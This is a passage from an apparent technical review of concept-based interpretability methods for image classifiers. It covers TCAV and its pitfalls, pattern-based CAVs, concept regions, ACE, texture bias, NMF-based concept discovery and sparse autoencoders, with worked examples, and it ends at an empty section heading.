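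A concept's TCAV score can depend on the layer. In a network trained on Elements, the scores for "cross" suggested a positive influence on "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer, so a failure to detect crosses does not explain the contradiction. In a ResNet-50, stripes appeared to influence "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but not in earlier ones. The influence of stripes on "zebra" that Kim and colleagues found in early layers of GoogLeNet is therefore not a general rule for textures.

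Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding one in an earlier layer always has the same effect as adding the other in a later layer. A rectifier between the layers is enough to prevent this. Suppose a step along the first CAV lowers the input to a rectifier by 1. The output falls by 1 if the input was 3 but by only 0.5 if the input was 0.5, so no single vector in the later layer can match both changes. Nicolson and colleagues searched directly for a matching vector, and even the best one left an error. They suggest that CAVs from different layers represent different components of a concept and recommend testing several layers.

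A CAV can also be entangled with a related concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. When all combinations of colour and shape were equally likely, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively associated. When only triangles could be red, the two CAVs were slightly similar, and when red and triangles always occurred together, they were nearly the same.

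This affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. In the second version, "red" had a high score even though colour was irrelevant to the class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on red. The score was high because the CAV for "red" pointed partly towards triangles. CAVs for different colours also tended to point away from each other, so the one for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green". Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting a score.

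Kim and colleagues join the activations from all image positions into one vector, so the CAV has separate weights for each position. If all the striped examples have stripes on the left, the CAV can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues rearrange the weights into the layer's grid and calculate their size at each position. The sizes were nearly uniform across the grid when the examples had stripes in varied places, but when the stripes were always in one place, the weights there were large.

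Because of this dependence, the same method can test whether a network treats a texture or part differently according to where it appears. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, but CAVs for the same concepts on the right often did no better than random directions.

### When the classifier's direction misses the concept

A CAV from a classifier is a direction for detecting a concept, which may differ from the direction that encodes it. TCAV nevertheless assumes that adding the CAV to the activations would add the concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows how this assumption can fail.

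Suppose stripes raise unit 1 by 1, while brightness raises both units equally.

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark, plain | 1 | 1 |
| Bright, plain | 3 | 3 |
| Dark, striped | 2 | 1 |
| Bright, striped | 4 | 3 |

Neither unit alone separates the striped images from the plain ones, but unit 1 minus unit 2 is 1 for striped images and 0 for plain ones. The linear classifier with the widest margin therefore has the direction (0.71, −0.71). Its negative weight on unit 2 cancels brightness, so the classifier detects stripes well. But stripes actually raise unit 1 by 1 and leave unit 2 unchanged, so their effect is (1, 0).

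If the gradient of the zebra score is (1, 2), stripes raise the score at a rate of 1, but the rate along the classifier's direction is 0.71 × 1 − 0.71 × 2 = −0.71. If every zebra photograph has this gradient, the TCAV score is 0, even though stripes raise the zebra score in every photograph.

Pahde and colleagues instead use the direction that best predicts the activations from the concept label, which they call a pattern-based CAV. When the concept is simply present or absent, this is the difference between the average activation vectors of the two sets:

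$$v_C = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} a_i^+ - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} a_j^-$$

In the example, the averages are (3, 2) for striped images and (2, 2) for plain ones, so the difference is (1, 0), the correct direction for stripes. This works because brightness is balanced across the two sets. If all the striped examples were bright and all the plain ones dark, the difference would be (4, 3) − (1, 1) = (3, 2), which mixes stripes with brightness. Averaging can remove variation unrelated to the concept, but not variation that regularly accompanies it.

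To test the directions, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differed only in one concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. The difference between the activation vectors of the two images in a pair gave the true direction. In every convolutional layer of VGG-16 and on all three datasets, pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction than CAVs from a linear classifier, but the classifier's CAVs were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend classifiers for detecting a concept and pattern-based CAVs for testing or changing its effect.

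They also tested object parts, using artificial images of birds from ten classes. One part, such as the wing or beak, determined each class, and the other parts were random. A network could classify the birds correctly only by using that part, so the part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. On VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern-based CAVs always gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the CAVs from classifiers did not. In VGG-16, the classifier's CAV even gave the wing a negative influence for some birds whose wings determined their class.

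On ResNet-18, every type of CAV got the best possible result, although the concepts were poorly localised. This may be weak evidence of the CAVs' quality, because scores are forced to 0 or 1 when only averaging and a weighted sum remain before the output. The measure also treats 0 and 1 as equally good, so it can't detect a CAV that points the wrong way. The comparison with the true direction is stronger evidence for the pattern-based method.

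To correct a VGG-16 that had learned to use the timestamp as a sign of melanoma, Pahde and colleagues retrained it with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV. The share of attribution on the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern-based CAV, but only to between 54% and 60% with CAVs from four kinds of linear classifier.

### Concepts that occupy several clusters

Neither method works if no single direction represents the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Its training requires it to separate the four animals, but not to put the two striped ones on the same side of a boundary. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations of (0, 0) for tigers, (1, 1) for zebras, (0, 1) for lions and (1, 0) for cows. A straight line can separate any one animal from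 the rest, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The averages for striped and plain animals are both (0.5, 0.5), so the pattern-based CAV is zero.

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region, which can consist of several separate clusters. They start from a kernel $\kappa$, a function that is larger the closer two activation vectors are. The density of a concept at a point $h$ is the average closeness to examples with the concept minus the average closeness to examples without it:

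$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(h, a_i^+) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(h, a_i^-)$$

With the kernel $\kappa(h, a) = e^{-\lVert h - a \rVert^2}$, a new image at (0.9, 0.9) has a closeness of 0.98 to the zebra, 0.20 to the tiger, and 0.44 to both the lion and the cow. The density is the average closeness to the two striped animals minus the average closeness to the other two, or 0.59 − 0.44 = 0.15. Because this is positive, the image counts as striped. An image near the tiger's corner would also count as striped. This calculation becomes slow with many examples, so Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier, which keeps only the examples needed to draw the region's boundary.

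In tests on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of 200 bird species, the regions detected concepts in new data considerably more accurately than ordinary CAVs, especially in the later layers. The tests used 200 examples with each concept and 200 without.

A region has no single direction, so Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's images that fall inside the region. For the birds, this share correlated at 0.86 with the proportion of images that people had labelled with the concept, compared with 0.52 for TCAV. For the digits, the correlations were 1.00 and 0.60.

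These correlations don't show that regions explain predictions better. The new score measures how often a concept occurs in a class, so it should match the labels if the concept detector is accurate. It would be near 1 for stripes and zebras even if the network didn't use stripes to recognize zebras. TCAV measures the concept's effect on the class score, which can differ from how common the concept is in that class.

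The network may also be unable to use such a region as one concept. The last hidden layer is followed only by a weighted sum, and no weighted sum can separate the striped animals in the four-animal example from the others. In that layer, the network represents "tiger" and "zebra" separately, and the analyst's classifier joins them into "striped". If the clusters are in an earlier layer, later units could still combine them.

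### More reliable scores

Recent work has focused on making CAVs faster to compute and their scores more reproducible. *FastCAV* (2025), by Schmalwasser and colleagues, replaces the trained classifier with a subtraction: the average activation vector of the concept images minus the average for all images, concept and comparison sets combined. The result points in the same direction as the difference between the two sets' averages, because the overall average lies on the line between them. This is about 46 times faster on average than training a classifier. In its developers' tests with TCAV, it led to insights similar to those from CAVs trained the usual way.

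Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much a CAV changes when the analyst draws new random images. They proved that, under mild conditions, the CAV's variance falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. Their experiments confirmed this for convolutional networks, a vision transformer, and models for text and tabular data.

The TCAV score doesn't always stabilize in the same way. For "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in a ResNet-50, its variance fell and then levelled off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to images whose sensitivity is close to zero. In the earlier table, turning the CAV by 16 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), changes the sensitivity of photograph 4 from −0.2 to 0.2, which raises the TCAV score from 0.8 to 1. If a photograph's true sensitivity is exactly zero, its sign remains equally likely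 to be positive or negative however many random images the analyst uses.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random images among several CAVs and averaging the TCAV scores. To get a stable direction, for example to correct a model, they recommend using as many random images as possible for each CAV and calculating the CAV from averages.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute the advice to divide the images. A CAV computed from fewer images is noisier, which pulls the expected score towards 0.5. Suppose an image's true sensitivity is two standard deviations above zero, given the noise in a CAV computed from all the images. The estimated sign is then correct 98% of the time. With a quarter of the images for each CAV, the noise doubles and the sign is correct 84% of the time. Averaging the four CAVs' scores makes the result steadier but doesn't remove this bias.

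Schnoor and colleagues instead train one CAV on all the images and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

$S_i$ is the sensitivity for image $i$, and $\tau_i$ is its standard deviation across repeated draws of the examples. $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below the value in brackets. A clearly positive sensitivity counts as nearly 1, a clearly negative one as nearly 0, and one near zero as about ½. If $\tau_i$ is 0.4 for all five zebra photographs, the same rotation of the CAV changes the score only from 0.81 to 0.87.

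Under their assumptions, which include bell-curve noise of known size, a version of this score has the same expected value as the average over several CAVs, and its variance is no larger. The two recommendations are partly compatible, because Wenkmann and Garreau assume the yes-or-no count, and averaging does help with that count.

Neither approach corrects a direction that is wrong for other reasons. Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept images fixed and vary only the random ones. If all the striped examples are bright, adding random images will make the CAV more reproducible, but the CAV will still mix stripes with brightness.

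## How are textures and parts found when nobody has named them?

TCAV can test only concepts that an analyst has already thought of. To learn how a classifier recognises basketball games, an analyst might test "ball", "hoop" and "wooden floor". Few would think of "jersey", but in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) found that the players' jerseys mattered most for this class in Inception V3, ahead of the ball. The training data probably explains this, since 48 of the 50 images they inspected contained a jersey.

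Automated Concept-based Explanations (ACE) found the jerseys by cutting up the images of a class, grouping similar pieces, and treating each group as a candidate concept. People still have to name the groups, but they do so after seeing them.

### From image segments to concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes, using 50 training images for each. The method has five steps:

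1. Divide each image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, at three resolutions of 15, 50 and 80 segments. Large segments tend to capture objects, medium ones parts, and small ones textures and colours.
2. Enlarge each segment to the size of the network's input, fill the space around it with grey, and record its activation vector in a late layer.
3. Group these vectors into 25 clusters with k-means, as Wang and colleagues did to find vehicle parts.
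4. Keep the 40 segments closest to each cluster's centre, and drop clusters that are small or come from only a few images.
5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, with its segments as the concept examples.

The fourth step removes clusters that form by coincidence. Asphalt appears in nearly every photograph of a police van, so many images contribute segments to its cluster. Segments from a patch of grass in a single photograph can also form a cluster, but that cluster reveals nothing about the class. Each image yields 145 segments, so a class yields 7,250, of which at most 25 × 40 = 1,000 are kept.

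The surviving clusters include both textures and parts. For lionfish, the important concepts included the spines and the skin texture. For police vans, they included the tyre and the police logo, while the asphalt was unimportant despite being common. For carousels, the lights mattered more than the seats.

### How coherent and important are the segments?

Ghorbani and colleagues first tested whether the segments in a cluster look alike to people. They showed 30 participants six images at a time and asked which one didn't belong. Participants answered correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts from Broden. The comparison favours ACE because ACE kept only the segments nearest each cluster's centre, whereas people label a wheel as a wheel even when it looks unusual.

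People found it harder to name the concepts than to recognize them. In a second test, participants saw four segments from one concept next to four random segments from the same class. They picked the real concept as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time, then described it in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", so they disagreed about whether the segments showed an object or a part.

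To measure the concepts' effect on the network, Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five most important ones from validation images. The network then misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. The holes left in the images may have caused some of these errors, since the network was not trained on images with pieces missing.

In the other test, they took segments from a class's four most important concepts and placed them at random on a blank image, making 100 such collages for each class. For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebras, the network classified more than 80% of the collages correctly. For over half of the classes, it classified more than 40% correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Patches of zebra skin, king snake pattern or basketball jersey were often enough for the network to recognize the class, even when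 they weren't arranged into an animal or a player.

### Texture bias and its revisions

The collages fit an earlier finding by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to give an image of a cat the skin texture of an elephant. A ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 64% to "Indian elephant" and almost none to any kind of cat.

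People and four networks classified 1,280 images, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50's matched the texture 77.9% of the time. The other three networks' answers also matched the texture more often than the shape.

A network's preference for texture over shape depends on its training images. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, the share of its choices that followed shape rather than texture rose from 22% to 81%. They also tested BagNets, which classify an image from small patches and can't use the arrangement of its parts. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet trained on ordinary ImageNet had the correct class among its top five answers for 70% of images,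 compared with 10% for one trained on the repainted images. Small patches are enough to classify much of ordinary ImageNet, so training on it puts little pressure on a network to learn overall shape.

Later researchers questioned whether the mixed images measure texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects mainly that the repainted surfaces also contain colours and small shapes, and that the texture covers the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested the objection about the background and found that removing the texture around the object raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images had.

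Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away fine detail to suppress texture. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt shape, using a coarse grid for overall shape and a finer one for local shape. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

| Observer | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled |
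|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained on captioned images | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy from the fine shuffle than from smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. However, by their measures the smoothing left about half of the texture in place, so the 80% figure may understate how much the network relies on texture. The result also depends on the kind of image, since networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs lost much more accuracy when texture was suppressed.

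*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the original mixed images are hard to recognise. When networks could predict any of their classes, they identified the shape correctly in 4% of these images and the texture in 21%. A ratio of shape to texture answers hides this low accuracy, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same ratio as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

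Kim, Lee and colleagues' own benchmark shows shape and texture in separate images, and its score depends on how highly a network ranks the correct class. A ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this benchmark, where 0.5 means no preference, and 0.77 on the old one. But the researchers chose ten classes with a distinctive shape and ten with a distinctive texture, so the near-even result may not hold for ImageNet as a whole.

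These revisions also change how we should read ACE's collages. The collages show that the network can recognize some classes without the object's overall arrangement. But because the segments keep their local shapes, such as the points of a lionfish's spines, the collages can't separate the effect of texture from that of small shapes.

### Splitting an activation vector into parts

K-means assigns each segment to one cluster, although a segment may show both stripes and grass. Matrix factorisation allows a mixture. It approximates a table of activation vectors $A$, with one row per image piece, as the product of two smaller tables:

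$$A \approx U W^\top$$

Each column of $W$ is a direction, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each direction a piece contains. The directions form a small dictionary, learned without labels. In non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), no entry of $U$ or $W$ may be negative.

Suppose that a layer has three units and that three patches of a zebra photograph have the activation vectors (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 2). Two directions rebuild all three exactly:

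$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&2\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The first patch shows only stripes and the second only grass, so we can name the directions "stripes" and "grass". The third patch contains both. The middle unit responds to both patterns, and the factorisation divides its response of 2 in the third patch equally between them.

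K-means with two clusters can't place the third patch well, since it is equally far from the other two. If the patch is grouped with the stripes, that cluster's centre moves to (2, 1.5, 1), which partly represents grass.

Principal component analysis (PCA) handles mixtures, but its directions are harder to name. In this example they are (1, 0, −1) and (1, 1, 1), ignoring length. Projecting onto the first gives 2 for stripes, −2 for grass and 0 for the patch with both, as if the two patterns had cancelled out.

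Lee and Seung (2001) contrast three methods in general terms. PCA relies on components cancelling each other out, clustering gives mutually exclusive prototypes, and non-negative matrix factorization combines components by adding them. In *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (1999), they had proposed the non-negativity constraint as a way to learn parts.

Non-negativity favours parts because the factorisation can only add directions together. Suppose one direction were the whole scene, (2, 2, 2), and the other were grass, (0, 1, 2). Rebuilding the patch that shows only stripes would mean subtracting the grass from the scene, which the constraint forbids, so stripes must have a separate direction.

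This argument works only if some patches contain just one of the patterns. Suppose every patch contains both, such as (4, 3, 2), which is two parts stripes and one part grass, and (2, 3, 4), which is one part stripes and two parts grass. The stripe and grass directions still rebuild both patches, but the two patches themselves would also work as directions. Both solutions are exact and non-negative, and the data give no basis for choosing the one that separates stripes from grass. If zebras always stood in grass and every patch were large enough to include some of it, NMF might never isolate the stripes.

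### From concepts back to the class score

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal et al., 2020) applies this idea to whole feature maps. Its method, ICE, treats the activation vector at every position of every image as a row of the table, without segmenting the images. For 400 images at stage 5 of ResNet-50, the table would have 400 × 49 = 19,600 rows of 2,048 numbers.

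Multiplying $U$ by $W^\top$ approximately reconstructs the activation vectors, which the remaining layers can turn into class scores. The difference between these scores and the original ones measures how much information the concepts have lost. ACE cannot be checked this way, because it discards most segments and records only which cluster the rest belong to.

If only averaging and a weighted sum follow the layer, the class score can be split among the concepts as in the earlier three-unit example. With the same weights of 1, 1 and −1, one unit of "stripes" adds 2 + 1 − 0 = 3 and one unit of "grass" adds 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, so the third patch, which has one unit of each, adds 3 − 1 = 2.

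Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with k-means and PCA. PCA preserved the network's predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means did worst. They then tested the concepts on 157 people, each of whom saw concepts from only one method. Participants looked at an image with a highlighted region and chose the matching concept from five, each shown with example images, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

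| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was clearly better than PCA in all three settings, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception V3. PCA preserved the most information, but people could hardly match its directions to images, so reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide to whether a concept makes sense. NMF's main advantage over clustering is that it loses less information and is about as easy to understand, or easier.

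### Crops, sub-concepts and concept maps

Fel, Picard and colleagues developed another version of the method in *CRAFT* (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization, 2022). They apply NMF to rectangular crops of images. A crop has no grey surround, and networks often train on crops, so it should resemble their training data more closely than one of ACE's segments does. They select images that the network assigns to a class, even if the label differs, so that the concepts can also explain the network's mistakes.

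Fel and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon, which a ResNet-50 classified as "shovel". CRAFT identified two influential concepts, which they interpret as dirt and ski trousers. Dirt often appears in photographs of shovels, and so do people in ski trousers clearing snow from a drive. An ordinary heatmap could have highlighted the astronaut's legs, but it could not have linked them to snow shovelling. For the class "chain saw", the concepts included the engine and the blade, along with jeans, a human head and a tree trunk.

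CRAFT can also break up concepts that are too broad. Towards the end of a network, the activation vectors of a class's images become more alike, because the last layer only has to separate the classes. Different textures and parts may therefore share one direction. When a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations in an earlier layer. This can produce several sub-concepts, and in tests people usually found that a crop fitted its sub-concept better than the original concept.

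To measure how important a concept is, Fel and colleagues vary its amount and observe the effect on the class score. They multiply the amount of each concept $i$ by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, and compute the class score $Y$. The total Sobol index is the share of the score's variance that remains, on average, when all the other multipliers are fixed:

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

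$M_{\sim i}$ stands for all multipliers except $M_i$. In the patch with stripes and grass, the score is $Y = 3M_1 - M_2$. Both multipliers have the same variance, so stripes and grass contribute to the variance of $Y$ in the ratio $3^2$ to $1^2$, which gives indices of 0.9 and 0.1. TCAV would give 1 for stripes and 0 for grass, because it counts only whether the score rises. The Sobol index measures the size of an effect but not its sign, so it doesn't show that grass lowers the zebra score.

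The index also includes interactions between concepts. If a later layer responded only to stripes and grass together, with $Y = M_1 M_2$, each concept would have an index of 4/7, or about 0.57. The two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the concepts' joint effect.

Finally, CRAFT shows where a concept appears in an image. Attribution methods such as Grad-CAM normally explain a class score, but they can also explain the amount of "stripes" in the image. This produces a separate heatmap for each concept, so positive and negative influences no longer cancel within one map.

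For a new image with activation vector $a$, CRAFT finds the amounts by searching for the non-negative $u$ that minimises $\lVert a - uW^\top \rVert^2$. This makes backpropagation difficult, because it would normally have to pass through every step of the search. Fel and colleagues avoid that with implicit differentiation, which starts from the conditions that the best $u$ must satisfy and calculates how $u$ has to change to keep satisfying them when $a$ changes slightly.

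### Segments out of context and concepts chosen by hand

All these methods depend on how the analyst prepares the image pieces. ACE stretches a small segment to fill the input and surrounds it with grey, which changes its scale and proportions and adds an artificial edge. The network may respond to these changes as well as to the texture or part. CRAFT avoids the grey but still enlarges the crops, and a rectangle may contain several parts at once. ICE neither adds grey nor enlarges crops, but its concept maps are as coarse as the layer's grid.

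The analyst also decides how many concepts to look for. ACE uses 25 clusters, and Zhang and colleagues used 10 directions in their study with people. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network distinguishes these surfaces or the method had split one concept into three.

Changing the number of concepts can change the concepts themselves. PCA keeps its existing directions and adds another, but Zhang and colleagues note that NMF finds a new set each time. Outliers can also shift a k-means cluster. Even with a fixed number of directions, NMF may produce different solutions on different runs, although Fel and colleagues found little variation in their experiments.

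In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) address several of these problems with a method called HU-MCD. They segment images with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network trained to outline objects and parts. They then pass each segment through the classifier with a mask that excludes positions outside the segment from every layer after the first. The segment keeps its original size and place, and the space around it doesn't need to be filled in.

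HU-MCD sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image. It represents each concept with several directions instead of one, so a concept can vary in more than one way. A remainder captures whatever the concepts miss, and the contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the class score.

Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD, the method HU-MCD builds on. They asked 41 people to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class.

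| Method | Correct matches | Concepts rated recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% |
| ACE | 43% | 46% |
| MCD | 31% | 50% |

ACE's 43% is far below its 99% in the odd-one-out test. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests that a cluster can look coherent and still be hard to tell apart from other clusters of the same class. The study covered ten classes and didn't include ICE or CRAFT, so it doesn't show that HU-MCD is better than either.

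Part of the improvement may also come from SAM rather than from the classifier. SAM learned from outlines that people had checked or drawn, so its segments are likely to look meaningful whatever the classifier computes. It may also favour parts such as wheels over textures such as stripes, because textures have no outline. For example, SAM is more likely to return the whole flank of a zebra than the pattern on it.

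Researchers also still make some choices by hand. HU-MCD ignores masks that cover less than 1% of the image, and Grobrügge and colleagues keep only clusters with more than 50 segments, a rule they took from ACE. These rules can discard a small part or a rare texture before anyone tests its importance.

In most of these experiments, the researchers also searched one class at a time. Separate searches through zebra and tiger images may each return a direction for stripes, but they don't show whether the network uses the same direction for both animals. To find out, an analyst has to compare the two directions or learn one dictionary from images of many classes.

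## What do sparse autoencoders recover in vision models?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a single dictionary from the activation vectors of images from many classes. It typically has far more entries than the layer has units, but only a small share should be active for any one vector. If the network represents stripes the same way on zebras, tigers and deckchairs, one entry can represent the stripes on all three, and an analyst can check this by looking at the images that activate it.

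### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is a small network with two parts. Its encoder converts an activation vector $a$ into a list of strengths $z_i$, one for each dictionary entry. Its decoder multiplies each entry's direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the vector:

$$z = \text{relu}(W(a - b) + c), \qquad \hat{a} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$, the offsets $b$ and $c$, and the directions to minimise the loss

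$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

The penalty favours directions that match recurring patterns. In the earlier three-unit layer, the zebra's flank had the activation vector (3, 4, 0). A single entry along (0.6, 0.8, 0) rebuilds this vector exactly with a strength of 5. A dictionary with one entry per unit also rebuilds it exactly, but needs strengths of 3 and 4, which total 7. A "striped" entry therefore lowers the loss if striped patches are common.

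The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If only one entry is active, with correct strength $s$ and encoded strength $z$, the loss is $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = s - \lambda/2$. A top-k SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest encoder values. With $k = 2$, values of 5, 3, 0.8 and −1 become 5, 3, 0 and 0. A variant called BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of images, so a crowded scene can have more active entries than an empty one.

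Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) differ from matrix factorisation mainly in the size of their dictionaries. The factorisation method ICE used 10 directions per class in its study with people. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) learned 12,288 directions for layers with 384 or 768 units. Factorisation also has to search for the best strengths of its directions for every new image, while an SAE's encoder computes them in one step.

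This single step limits which concepts an entry can detect. With a rectifier, an entry is active on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove that one entry can separate the vectors that show a concept from those that don't only if no weighted average of the first group equals a weighted average of the second. In the earlier four-animal example, with tigers at (0, 0), zebras at (1, 1), lions at (0, 1) and cows at (1, 0), the striped animals and the unstriped ones both average to (0.5, 0.5), so no single entry can detect "striped".

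Two entries together can pick out the striped animals. If one is active when $a_1 - a_2 > -0.5$ and the other when $a_2 - a_1 > -0.5$, both are active for tigers and zebras, but only one is active for lions and for cows. Zhang and colleagues show that such combinations work as long as no plain animal lies among the weighted averages of the striped ones. With a plain horse at (0.5, 0.5), no such combination would work. These proofs concern what an SAE could represent, and training may not find the right entries even when they exist.

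A top-k SAE misses different concepts. It can set an entry with a positive value to zero because other entries have larger values. It also keeps the same number of entries active for every vector, but Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Projecting Assumptions* that some concepts need more dimensions than others. They conclude that SAEs of different designs recover different concepts.

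### One vector per image or one per patch

Analysts often train an SAE on one vector per image, such as the classification token of a vision transformer. This suits concepts that describe a whole scene, but it makes textures and parts harder to separate. For example, the vector may encode that something is orange but not which part.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on whole-image vectors of bird photographs and looked for entries that match "orange upperparts". Three of the four images with the strongest activation showed birds whose orange plumage was on the underside, so the entries had captured the colour but not the part.

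Training on patch vectors keeps each patch's location and supplies many training vectors per image instead of one. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this approach for vision transformers, using ordinary ReLU SAEs and patch vectors drawn at random from many images. An analyst can colour in the patches where an entry is active and see whether they cover a wing, fur or the background.

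An SAE trained on patches treats each patch independently, even though textures and objects extend over many adjacent patches. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) reports that entries therefore fail to activate on some parts of the texture or object they detect, which leaves holes in the map. Its remedy, SPATIAL-SAE, estimates a smooth component of each patch's strengths from the surrounding patches and uses the patch itself to explain only the remainder.

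### Curves, rabbit ears and rippling water

The best-known result comes from the early layers of InceptionV1, which contain a much-studied family of neurons that respond to curved edges. Each neuron responds to curves at a particular orientation, and there are gaps between the orientations they cover. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on these layers and found additional curve detectors that fill in gaps. Someone who had inspected only single neurons might have concluded that the network ignores curves at those orientations, but it represents them through several neurons at once.

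Object parts appear in later layers. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that its variant of the method found separate concepts for a rabbit's ears, body, face and paws, while an ordinary top-k SAE produced coarser, less structured concepts.

Chiaburu and colleagues trained an SAE on patch vectors computed from bird photographs by DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. They give two examples of entries that mainly represent textures, one for water surfaces and one for tree branches. A language model given only captions of the patches described the water entry in terms of ripples, waves and reflections, and the branch entry in terms of rough texture, knots and twists. Several people who saw the images gave similar descriptions. Both entries represent the background rather than the bird, like the unit for grass that Zeiler and Fergus found.

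*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examines which entries of a DINOv2 dictionary matter for different tasks. Outlining objects relied on entries for boundaries, and estimating depth relied on three families of visual cues. Classification relied on "Elsewhere" detectors, which are active everywhere except on the object. Someone who saw such an entry's map might well mistake it for a background detector, even though its activity depends on the object being there.

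Some dictionaries separate parts less cleanly. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a convolutional classifier of aircraft types. The dictionary entries only partially matched the parts that people name, and some were polysemantic or depended on context.

### Linking parts to whole objects

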